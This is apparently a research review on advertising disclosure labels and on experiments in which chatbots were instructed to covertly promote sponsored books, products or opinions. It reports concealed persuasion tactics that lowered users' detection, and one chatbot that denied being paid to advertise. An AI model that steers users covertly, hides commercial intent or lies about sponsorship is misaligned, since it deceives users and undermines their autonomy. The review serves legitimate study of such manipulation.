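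### Timing, wording and awareness of the label

On every outcome in the table, results differed between studies by more than chance would produce, so Eisend and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. Timing mattered a good deal. The average correlation with attitude to the brand was −0.348 for labels shown after the content and −0.048 for labels shown at other times, and for credibility the figures were −0.423 and −0.014. The researchers had expected late labels to harm the brand more by activating more persuasion knowledge, but understanding of intent was about the same for late labels (0.278) as for the rest (0.254). Perhaps people resent finding out afterwards. Only five of the results on understanding came from late labels, though, so the explanation remains open.

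The wording affected recognition and understanding separately, roughly as the path model predicts. Labels that used the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.418 with recognition, against 0.204 for those that didn't. Labels that mentioned persuasive intent had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding, against 0.203 for those that didn't. This gives some support for spelling out the intent, but it rests on six results, and labels that mentioned intent didn't have a significantly different effect on brand attitude or behavioural intention. Naming the brand in the label raised recall of it (0.319, against −0.040 for labels that left it out). That is awkward for regulators, because readers need to know who paid, and telling them gives the brand another mention.

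In samples where everyone was aware of the label, its correlation with recognition was 0.396, compared with 0.209 in the other samples. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, an earlier review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, similarly concluded that few people are aware of disclosures but those who are do use their persuasion knowledge. People who notice labels unprompted may already be more alert to advertising, so these findings don't prove that making everyone look at the label would double its effect. Awareness made almost no difference to the label's correlation with understanding of intent (0.267 against 0.255).

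Labels did little for children and adolescents. The correlation between labels and recognition was 0.019 among minors, compared with 0.300 among adults. To design a better label, Boerman, Rozendaal and Van Reijmersdal (2023), in *Kijkwijzer icon*, held a workshop with minors and then surveyed 248 minors about possible pictograms. This produced three pictograms that minors associated with advertising and considered suitable, but none improved advertising literacy in a preregistered experiment with 656 minors. Evidently, a symbol that people can interpret when asked about it won't necessarily help them while they watch a video.

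Eisend and colleagues ran about 100 of these comparisons, one feature at a time, so around five would look significant by chance. The results for timing and for the words "advertising" and "persuasive intent" are among the strongest. Several others, including the result for awareness, barely pass the usual significance threshold.

### From intentions to purchases

Eisend and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of having a label at all, so they had to leave out studies with no unlabelled group, including Wojdynski and Evans's comparison of label positions. As a result, the labels compared in the meta-analysis mostly come from different studies, which also differ in their products, media and participants. Experiments that randomly assign people to different labels are a better guide to label design.

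A larger gap is that the outcome closest to a purchase is behavioural intention, which people report by ticking a box about what they are likely to do, without spending anything. The average correlation for intention is −0.023, equivalent to about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Someone annoyed by a label may say she won't buy the product and later buy it because it is cheap, or may forget the label and remember the brand. The path model leaves out intention because the researchers found too few correlations between it and the other variables.

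*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) is a newer meta-analysis, limited to paid posts by social media personalities. It combined 1,531 results from 251 papers, though only some of these concern labels. Disclosing the sponsorship raised persuasion knowledge more than in the earlier meta-analysis, with a correlation of 0.36. Its effects on attitude (−0.01), engagement with the post (0.01) and purchase intention (0.06) were all indistinguishable from zero. None of the results measured how disclosure affected actual purchases or sales.

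Labels may raise persuasion knowledge without changing attitudes much because the two are only weakly related. In the same data, their correlation was only −0.15, and even that wasn't clearly different from zero. If that correlation were entirely causal, a label that raised persuasion knowledge by 0.36 would shift attitude by about −0.05, which could easily go undetected in a meta-analysis of such varied studies.

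Pan and colleagues suggest that followers have come to accept disclosures as a routine part of the business. The 2020 meta-analysis offers some support for this, since labels harmed attitudes to the brand less in later studies, while their effects on recognition and understanding showed no clear trend. If people keep noticing sponsorship but stop holding it against the brand, recognition becomes a steadily worse measure of protection. Accepting sponsorship may also be a sensible choice for people who find a paid review useful.

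Other recent reviews are consistent with this picture but add little precision. *Sponsored!* (2026), a review chapter covering 46 experiments on influencer marketing, reports that disclosures generally improve advertising literacy, but that they reduce persuasion in some studies, increase it in others and have no effect on it in still others. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of persuasion knowledge in general, notes that such knowledge usually makes people evaluate marketers' actions less favourably, but that findings vary considerably.

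### Do explicit warnings work better?

A sponsorship label is a weak warning because readers learn only that somebody paid and must work out what that implies. Psychologists have spent decades testing more explicit warnings, which tell people that a speaker is about to argue for a certain position or try to change their minds.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined these experiments in two meta-analyses. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people who received the same message. This is a fair-sized effect, perhaps three quarters larger than the effect of labels on attitude to the brand. A warning may give people time to rehearse their own views and think of objections. It may also provoke reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to decide.

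The warnings reduced persuasion but did not eliminate it. In seven studies that made the comparison, people who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 of a standard deviation closer to the speaker's position than people who received neither. That estimate is uncertain, and a more cautious calculation that allows for differences between studies does not rule out an effect of zero.

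Twenty other studies measured attitudes after the warning but before any message had arrived. In these, warnings had the opposite effect, moving people towards the position they expected to hear by 0.37 of a standard deviation. The shift was large when people expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04). Wood and Quinn think that people dislike the prospect of looking gullible, so they change their opinions in advance to avoid seeing themselves as having been persuaded. Three small studies that announced only the topic, and not the speaker's position, found no reliable shift. This fits Wood and Quinn's explanation, because people can't agree in advance with a position they don't know. The shift seems to be temporary, and people usually resisted the message once it arrived. An experimenter who measured opinions straight after a warning could therefore conclude that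 it had backfired, even if it would have increased resistance to the message itself.

Resisting persuasion also took effort. In three experiments, warnings stopped reducing persuasion when people did a distracting task between the warning and the message. In the clearest case, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.5 standard deviations without the distraction and not at all with it, though each group had only about 20 people. In five of the six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people, warnings produced more resistance when it mattered more. These results agree with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy customers are less likely to consider a salesperson's hidden motive.

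These conditions limit how far the forewarning research applies to advertising. Wood and Quinn selected studies in which the message opposed what people already believed. A student who hears that a speaker will call for higher tuition fees already has an opposing view and good reason to defend it. A shopper who wants a novel or a pair of shoes usually has no settled opinion about the promoted brand, so she has no counterarguments ready and may not care enough to look for any. Still, the available evidence suggests that a warning and a label can reinforce each other. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) varied both at once and found that adding a forewarning made a sponsorship label more likely to provoke distrust of the content and, through that distrust, reactance. However, increasing distrust doesn't ensure that people will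 distrust the right things.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

All the label experiments so far give both groups the same content, so only the reader can respond to the disclosure. In real life, the person giving the advice also knows about the disclosure and may change the advice in response.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosing an adviser's incentive in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in several jars and paid them for accuracy. These estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggested figure from an adviser, another participant who could look closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, and others when it was high. When advisers were paid for high answers, the researchers told some estimators about the incentive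 and did not tell others.

Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up gave higher figures when they knew that estimators would be told about the incentive. Estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they did worse than estimators who were not told. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to his figure and the estimator to subtract only another $2, her estimate ends up $2 further from the truth.

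Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they say. They also suggested that advisers may feel licensed to exaggerate because the estimators have had fair warning. Estimators discount too little because they don't know how much to subtract, even when they know that an adviser gains from a high figure, and because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it.

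Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the situation. The same three researchers found it again in 2011, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, but also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side remedied the insufficient discounting. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosure could lower people's trust in an adviser but increase the pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. But a 2013 experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, found neither harm nor benefit. Sah and Loewenstein then showed in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose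 it. This effect on advisers may be the best argument for disclosure, since it doesn't require the listener to do anything.

Publishers and influencers may not behave like the advisers in the jar study, since they have reputations to protect and deal with the same audience repeatedly. But the 2020 meta-analysis can't rule out that they do, because comparing one article with and without its label can't show whether writers praise a product more freely when they know the label will be there. To test this, a researcher would have to tell some writers in advance that their work will carry a label, then compare what they write and how readers respond to it.

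### What a label does to unlabelled content

Labels can also affect the items that don't have them. Gordon Pennycook and three colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. They showed people true and false news headlines, with warnings attached to some of the false ones. The warnings made the marked headlines less believable. But people who saw the warnings found the unmarked false headlines more believable than a control group that saw no warnings did, apparently because some took the absence of a warning to mean that a fact-checker had approved the headline. When the researchers also marked true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, because an unmarked headline then looked merely unchecked.

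When a platform labels some advertisements, readers can reasonably infer that unlabelled items are less likely to be advertisements, which makes the inference hard to prevent. Suppose 40 of every 100 items in a feed are advertisements and the platform labels half of them. Of the 80 unlabelled items, 20 are advertisements, so a reader who knows these figures should lower her estimate that any unlabelled item is an advertisement from 40 percent to 25 percent. If the platform labels 36 of the 40, only 4 of the remaining 64 items are advertisements, and her estimate should fall to about 6 percent. She is better informed on average, but she trusts each unlabelled advertisement more than she would in a feed with no labels. An advertiser therefore gains more from evading the labelling rules as more of the other advertisers comply.

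Pennycook and his colleagues studied the accuracy of headlines, and people may reason differently about payment. Someone who has never thought about whether a post is paid for won't draw conclusions from a missing label, and may even become more suspicious of everything after seeing a few labels. To find out which happens, an experimenter would have to measure reactions to an unlabelled advertisement while varying whether the items around it are labelled. The usual design compares one advertisement with and without its own label, so it doesn't measure this effect.

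## How often do chatbot users notice that they are being steered towards a product?

Since 2024, three research teams have tested whether users notice when a chatbot promotes a product in its answers. Two teams had people choose a book with help from a chatbot that secretly favoured one. The share who said they noticed this ranged from one in seven to three in five. The third team had a chatbot include advertisements while helping people with everyday tasks. Most people noticed the brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising.

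### Choosing between two novels

The earliest and simplest experiment was reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Tobias Werner and four colleagues recruited 601 people in the United Kingdom in January 2024 and analysed 528 of them after excluding people who failed attention checks and similar tests. Each participant had ten minutes to chat with ReadMentorAI, a book assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy in a hypothetical purchase. The novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, had similar prices and ratings on Amazon, and the researchers wanted a pair that few people would have strong feelings about.

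The assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood* with one group and *Kafka on the Shore* with the other. Its instructions were to emphasise the strengths of the favoured book, gently point out the weaknesses of the other, tell the truth, and make it hard for customers to guess which the seller preferred. In one published conversation, a customer says they like fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admits that *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats, is closer to their taste. Then it compliments the customer on being open to new genres and recommends the realistic *Norwegian Wood* instead. Later it warns that the loose ends in *Kafka* might be frustrating. At the end, the customer says the assistant has made a compelling argument for *Norwegian Wood*.

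Werner and colleagues estimated that about 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other novel. Each participant chose only once, so the estimate comes from comparing the group pushed towards one novel with the group pushed towards the other. If both pushes were equally strong, each changed the choice of about 18 percent of people compared with a neutral conversation.

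After choosing a book, participants said whether they felt that ReadMentorAI "was trying to influence your choice towards a particular book". Sixty-one percent said yes, and 96 percent of those then named the right book. People who were guessing would have been right about half the time, so most of the 61 percent probably based their answers on something they noticed in the conversation.

Participants had many chances to notice the steering. On average the assistant mentioned the favoured book about 15 times and the other one about 9 times, and a typical participant sent it eight messages. Participants also had unusual help, because the researchers, to avoid deceiving them, had explained at the start that ReadMentorAI represented a seller who would like to sell some books more than others. A shopper who has just read this already has a sales motive in mind, and Campbell and Kirmani found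 that in this condition even busy people take the motive into account. The 61 percent is therefore closer to a noticing rate for users who know that the seller has a preference than to one for users who suspect nothing.

Even with that help, 39 percent said no. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they could earn a bonus for answering the questions about steering correctly.

The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant. Werner and colleagues argue that it didn't need one, because choices after a neutral conversation would fall between those of the two steered groups. That is reasonable for measuring the effect on choices, but not for measuring how often people notice steering. Some people would presumably suspect a neutral assistant of steering them too, especially after reading that the seller had preferences, and the experiment can't show how many.

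The favoured novel gained a significant advantage among people who noticed the steering as well as among those who didn't. The advantage looked larger among those who hadn't noticed, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.09). Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. People with firm opinions about novels might be both quicker to notice the steering and harder to persuade. Participants were also asked about the steering after they had chosen, so some may have realised what the assistant was doing only when they were asked.

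### Advertisements inside everyday tasks

People ask chatbots about much more than shopping, and an operator could slip a product into almost any answer. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that does this and tested it on 179 people in the United States. They published the work in a journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.

Their system first assigns each request a topic from a list that Google developed for targeting advertisements. It then picks one of ten products for that topic at random, to imitate an auction among advertisers. A language model builds a profile of the user's likely age, job, interests and personality from what the user has typed. The chatbot receives the profile and the product, with instructions to mention the product subtly and favourably when relevant and to include a link.

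Participants believed they were helping to test a chatbot's personality. They used it for tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, then for a task of their own, and then for anything they liked. One set saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw the same kind with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Half of each set used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people.

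The survey first asked participants whether the chatbot had mentioned any products or brands. In the four groups that saw advertisements, between 67 and 88 percent of people noticed some, but the groups were so small that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Tang and colleagues report that fewer participants recognised the mentions as sponsored content. One participant noticed the course providers Coursera and LinkedIn Learning but assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the promotional links for references and thought they made the answers more credible.

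These explanations are reasonable, since a chatbot with no advertisers might well suggest Coursera too. But the participants had noticed the product without recognizing the intent to promote it, and researchers can't detect that by asking about brands.

In the labelled groups, about half of participants said no when the survey asked whether they had noticed or clicked on any "sponsored" buttons. The slides for *Ads That Talk Back* put the share who did notice at 51.7 percent. The question was about the button, so the figure doesn't show how many people recognised the advertising in the reply. Someone could easily miss a small link in the corner but find the sales talk above it obvious, or see the link and not know which part of the reply it referred to. No more than four people clicked on it. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a popular article by Tang and Shin (2026),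 says that half of the people who saw labelled advertisements did not notice the advertising language. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that half of users can't spot an advertisement in a chatbot's reply.

Many more people, roughly 18, typed a question or complaint about the advertising to the chatbot. One had counted three mentions of the same brand and asked whether the chatbot was its spokesman. A user who suspects steering and asks about it can end up less suspicious than before, because the chatbot may deny it. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained that it had lied.

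Some advertisements were noticeable because they were out of place. The chatbot wrote in one teacher's cover letter that the teacher liked making classroom materials with the design tool Canva, and the teacher identified this as inappropriate. Participants also viewed the products more negatively when GPT-3.5 promoted them than when GPT-4o did, and GPT-3.5 was worse at leaving out the advertisements when asked.

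Among participants using GPT-4o, those who saw unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than those who saw none. An operator therefore couldn't rely on complaints or low ratings to reveal that its advertising had gone too far. The experiment only weakly supports Tang and Shin's claim that the advertisements also influenced people's choices about products, because participants never chose or bought one. They described in their own words whether the chatbot had influenced them, and anyone who hadn't noticed the influence couldn't report it.

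### The eBook experiments

Salvi and colleagues measured both what people chose and whether they noticed they were being steered, in a setting much closer to online shopping. They ran two rounds in January and February 2026 with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, compiled from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and chose one that they expected to receive for free.

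Whenever a chatbot searched the catalogue for a participant, the software returned the five books that best matched the request and marked one at random as sponsored. Because the marking was random, sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20 percent of the time. A rate well above that must come from how the page or the chatbot presented the books.

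The experiment had five groups. The first used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time and put the two sponsored ones at the top without labelling them as sponsored. The second used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original catalogue description. The third used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so. The fourth group's chatbot promoted products just as strongly, but users were warned that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. The fifth group's chatbot had to persuade users while avoiding detection, for example by keeping its descriptions of all five books to a similar length.

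| Group | People | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 403 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
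| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and label | 400 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Putting sponsored books at the top of a search page had no clear effect, since 22.4 percent of people chose one and the difference from 20 percent could be due to chance. Listing them first in a chat didn't change much either. But instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share choosing a sponsored book to 61.2 percent, 34 points more than when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. The persuasion effect is this 34-point difference rather than the full 61.2 percent, because more than a quarter of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

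The warning and label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 15 points to a small increase, so they don't prove that the label was useless. Other label experiments have produced different results. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, but the labelled group took part about three weeks after the unlabelled persuasion group, so people weren't randomly assigned to see the label.

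Each chat participant talked to one of five models, all among the leading ones at the time. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Within each group, Salvi and colleagues found no reliable difference in how persuasive the models were. About 80 people used each model in each group, so they could have missed a modest difference, but a seller evidently doesn't need a particular company's model to get results like these.

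### Who noticed the promotion

Salvi and colleagues asked people "Did you notice any bias" in the assistant's recommendations, and those who said yes then marked the books they thought it favoured. A person's detection score is the share of their marked books that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Someone who marks two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50 percent.

The score reflects both whether users noticed bias and whether they correctly identified the books it concerned. In the persuasion group, 22.3 percent of users reported bias, and they were right about 80 percent of the books they marked, which gives the average score of 17.9 percent. The score was low mainly because few users noticed the promotion.

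Even in the two groups without active persuasion, about 11 percent of people reported bias, though there was little for them to notice beyond the order of the books. The hard sell raised that share by roughly 12 percentage points but moved 34 percent of people to a sponsored book, so at least some of the people it moved must not have reported bias.

When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, few users noticed it, but some evidently did. In that group, 14.6 percent reported bias, only 4 points more than in the group whose chatbot merely showed the sponsored book first. That difference could be chance, so it doesn't establish that anyone noticed. But the people who reported bias were right about 68 percent of the books they marked, compared with 38 percent in the group without persuasion.

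Concealment also weakened the persuasion, partly because the models toned down their praise and their criticism. Concealed persuasion beat simple placement by 14 points, less than half the effect of the hard sell. An operator who cared only about sales would choose the hard sell, since nearly four in five people said nothing about bias even then. Concealment makes commercial sense only if the operator expects being noticed to hurt the business, for instance through lost customers or a fine.

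### Did people want the books they chose?

A high rate of sponsored choices doesn't by itself mean that anyone was worse off. Salvi and colleagues tested how much participants valued their books by offering each of them a dollar to give theirs up. If the chatbot had persuaded people to choose books they didn't really want, more of them should have taken the money.

Between 30 and 39 percent of participants in each group kept the book, with no significant difference between any two groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. Participants' ratings fit that conclusion, since people in the persuasion groups were about as confident as everyone else that the book would suit them.

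In every group, more than 60 percent of people preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone gave up the book for two dollars. Most people probably cared little about which book they chose, and such choices may be easy for a chatbot to change. Those who kept the book may also have been acting on the chatbot's glowing description. Nobody measured whether participants enjoyed the books, which would have been a better test of the advice.

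The researchers then told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book barely changed in the search page group, but fell by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only showed the sponsored book first and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups.

The five-point change is small partly because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the unlabelled persuasion group, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, or 17 percent, gave it up after the debriefing. Some of the 152 had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored, so they had less reason to reconsider. The share who changed their minds may well have been higher among people who had kept a sponsored book. Five people switched from the dollar to the book.

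Participants who had seen the warning and the labels reacted to the debriefing almost exactly as the others did. If they had fully understood what the chatbot was doing, they should have learned nothing new from the explanation. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the labels which books had sponsors but still did not see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. After learning from the debriefing that they had been in a study of AI manipulation, some may also have given up the book out of irritation, or because they thought the researchers would expect it.

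### From one in seven to three in five

The noticing rates come from such different experiments that an average of them would mean nothing.

| Experiment | What participants were doing | What the chatbot had to do | What the survey asked about | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | Choosing between two novels, knowing the seller had a preference | Favour one novel subtly | An attempt to influence their choice | 61% |
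| Tang and colleagues, all groups with advertisements | Writing and planning tasks | Mention a product subtly and favourably | Any products or brands | 67–88% |
| Tang and colleagues, labelled groups only | The same | The same, with a "Sponsored" link | Any "sponsored" buttons | About 52% |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | Choosing from sets of five eBooks | Push the sponsored book hard, without saying so | Any bias in the recommendations | 22% |
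| Salvi and colleagues, warning and label | The same, after a warning | Push the sponsored book hard, with a label | Any bias in the recommendations | 40% |
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion | The same, with no warning | Push the sponsored book and avoid detection | Any bias in the recommendations | 15% |

The number of options probably explains a good part of the gap between the two book experiments. When there are only two novels, criticizing one helps the other, and a customer can keep both descriptions in mind, whereas five books leave much more to compare. The two-novel conversations also spent longer on the same books. ReadMentorAI's customers had ten minutes to hear the same recommendation repeatedly, while an eBook shopper could click on a title after the chatbot's first reply. No team deliberately varied the number of options or the length of the conversation, so this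 explanation is plausible but untested.

Bluntness is the only cause that has been tested almost directly. Telling the eBook chatbot to hide its aim lowered reports of bias from 22.3 to 14.6 percent. But bluntness can't explain why ReadMentorAI's customers noticed so much more often, because that chatbot was also told, at length, to be subtle. Either GPT-4 was bad at following those instructions or the setting made even gentle steering noticeable. Evidently, telling a chatbot to be subtle doesn't reliably predict how subtle it will seem to users.

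ReadMentorAI's customers knew that the seller had a preference, so the fairest comparison is with the eBook shoppers who had received a warning. That shrinks the gap from about 39 points to 21. The word "bias" could explain part of the remaining gap. Sixty percent of the eBook shoppers with a warning and labels reported no bias, and it is hard to believe that all of them had missed both. Some may have thought that an announced promotion isn't a bias, and others that the recommended book was simply the best match. In the groups without labels, too, a shopper who found the chatbot a bit pushy but thought its advice was sound could have answered no. The 22 and 15 percent may therefore somewhat underestimate how many people sensed a sales pitch.

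The models differ as well. GPT-4 was already an old model when the eBook experiments took place, and newer models may promote products more smoothly. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o is consistent with this, since participants liked the products less when the weaker model promoted them, but it does not show that people notice newer models' steering less often. Testing that would require putting an old model and a new one in the same shop with the same instructions, then asking users the same question afterwards.

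The two unlabelled eBook groups are the best available evidence on ordinary shoppers who have several products to choose from and no warning. Their results suggest that most such shoppers don't notice the steering. The figure of three in five is more relevant to shoppers who already know that the chatbot works for a seller and who are comparing two products at some length.

### Regular customers, real money and expensive purchases

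All three teams studied a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, but in real life people return to the same one for months. They might come to trust it and stop checking, or they might notice that it keeps recommending the same brand. The participant who complained about the third mention of a brand became suspicious in less than an hour, which gives some reason to think that repetition would help users notice the steering. An operator could respond by promoting each product less often. Tang and colleagues had their chatbot mention the product in every reply where it was remotely relevant, and they expect rarer advertisements to be harder to identify.

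Nobody spent their own money, either. The purchase in the two-novel experiment was imaginary, and the eBook shoppers risked only getting a free book they didn't like. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, so that only the chatbot's presentation could influence them, but this removed a defence that shoppers normally have. Someone about to spend $900 on a laptop would probably read a few reviews first, and might find a better model that the chatbot hadn't mentioned. It is much less clear whether people would be as careful with insurance or medical products, which are harder to compare.

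The catalogue also limited the harm. It contained only popular, well-liked books, and each sponsored title was already among the five closest matches to what the participant asked for. Steering someone from the best match to the fourth best does them little harm. They may also be less likely to notice, because the favoured book is still a sensible suggestion. To sell a product that is clearly worse than its rivals, a chatbot would have to make more misleading claims, and more users might notice. Advertisers would probably avoid that problem by promoting each product to people it already suits. Salvi and colleagues expect such matching to make persuasion stronger than it was with their randomly chosen books, and it could also make the promotion harder to notice.

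The participants probably had a better chance than most people of noticing the steering. About three quarters of the eBook shoppers used AI assistants at least a few times a week, and all of them had agreed to take part in studies that involve deception. Nearly everyone who tested the advertising chatbot had used ChatGPT before, and some said they recognised the advertising immediately because chatbots don't normally behave that way. That clue will no longer help users if advertising in chatbots becomes normal.

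## Do people notice when an AI system shifts their opinions?

In the eBook experiments, the software marked one book in five as sponsored, so a shopper who thought the chatbot was favouring a title was either right or wrong. Opinions have no such mark. A chatbot may dwell on the harms of social media because it was instructed to, because it has a leaning nobody intended, or because the evidence points that way. Someone reading about social media may also have no sponsor to suspect, whereas a shopper can ask who profits from a recommendation.

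Users' own views can make persuasion harder to notice. Someone who already thinks social media is harmful will probably find a one-sided case against it reasonable. People also often encounter AI-generated opinions as suggestions that finish their sentences while they write. Once writers have accepted a suggestion and changed a few words, they see the essay as their own and have little reason to search it for someone else's intent.

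A user who sees that an AI system's answers are slanted can still miss that they have changed her opinion. To notice the change, she has to remember what she thought before.

### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 US adults to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. Hidden prompts made the suggestions favor the view that social media is good for society in one assisted group and bad for society in the other.

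The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in someone's post matched the assistant's position. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

Participants then rated two statements about the assistant. The first was "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced". They were not balanced, since independent raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. But only 10 percent of participants who agreed with that side, and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it, rejected the statement. The second was "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument". Among participants who agreed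 with the intended side, 34 percent believed that the assistant had affected them, compared with about 20 percent of those who disagreed.

The people best at noticing the slant were the least likely to report that it had influenced them. They may have been right, since they also accepted fewer suggestions, or they may have assumed that noticing the slant had protected them.

Both statements are rather crude measures. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and an assistant can inspire an argument without changing anyone's mind. The false alarm rate is also unknown because nobody used a neutral assistant. Some of the 30 percent might have called any assistant unbalanced if it disagreed with them.

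Participants' recollections of their earlier opinions give better evidence that people miss their own change of mind. Jakesch and colleagues asked at the end of the task what participants had thought beforehand, because asking at the start might have committed them to an opinion. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If that figure is comparable with the shift of about 20 percent in current opinions, participants failed to notice a good part of the change, because they believed they had held the new view all along.

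This also makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable, because the researchers sorted people into them using the remembered opinions. Some people counted as having agreed with the assistant from the start may have been persuaded by it.

### The 2026 experiments and their warnings

Several of the same researchers followed this up with two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026).

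In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 and could accept them with the tab key. The third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant.

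People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. On this scale 3 meant "not sure", so half a point would take an undecided person halfway to the next answer. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the assistant did more than inform people of some good arguments for testing.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have already differed from other participants, so comparing them with everyone who wrote unaided could be biased. Still, their shift makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to people pasting in text to finish quickly.

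Few participants noticed that the assistant had shifted their opinions. About three quarters of those who wrote with it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments, Dolan reports.

The second experiment addressed the memory problem by recording the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal or a conservative side depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those who wrote unaided didn't move.

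The researchers warned some of these participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the work, told Dolan that this surprised the team because similar warnings had helped against misinformation.

Accounts differ on what the warning said. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, who recalled telling people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". The magazine describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News likens it to the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The difference matters because a writer who expects factual errors will check the facts, which does not help if the suggestions are true but one-sided.

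None of these accounts includes the direction of the bias. That may help explain why the result looks so much worse than those in the forewarning research that Wood and Quinn reviewed, where people mostly knew which position was coming and already opposed it. Someone who knows only that her assistant is "biased" has little to prepare against when writing about fracking, and she is busy writing. People debriefed afterwards faced another difficulty because they had just argued for the opinion they were supposed to reconsider.

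The second experiment doesn't rule out a modest reduction from warnings, because it split its participants among at least four groups averaging fewer than 280 people each. Telling people which way a system will argue is a different treatment, which researchers have tested separately in political conversations.

### How suggested words become the writer's own

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations for the shift. People might adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. The assistant's arguments might also come to mind most easily later. In each case the assistant influences writers through their own behaviour, which would explain why they don't experience it as persuasion.

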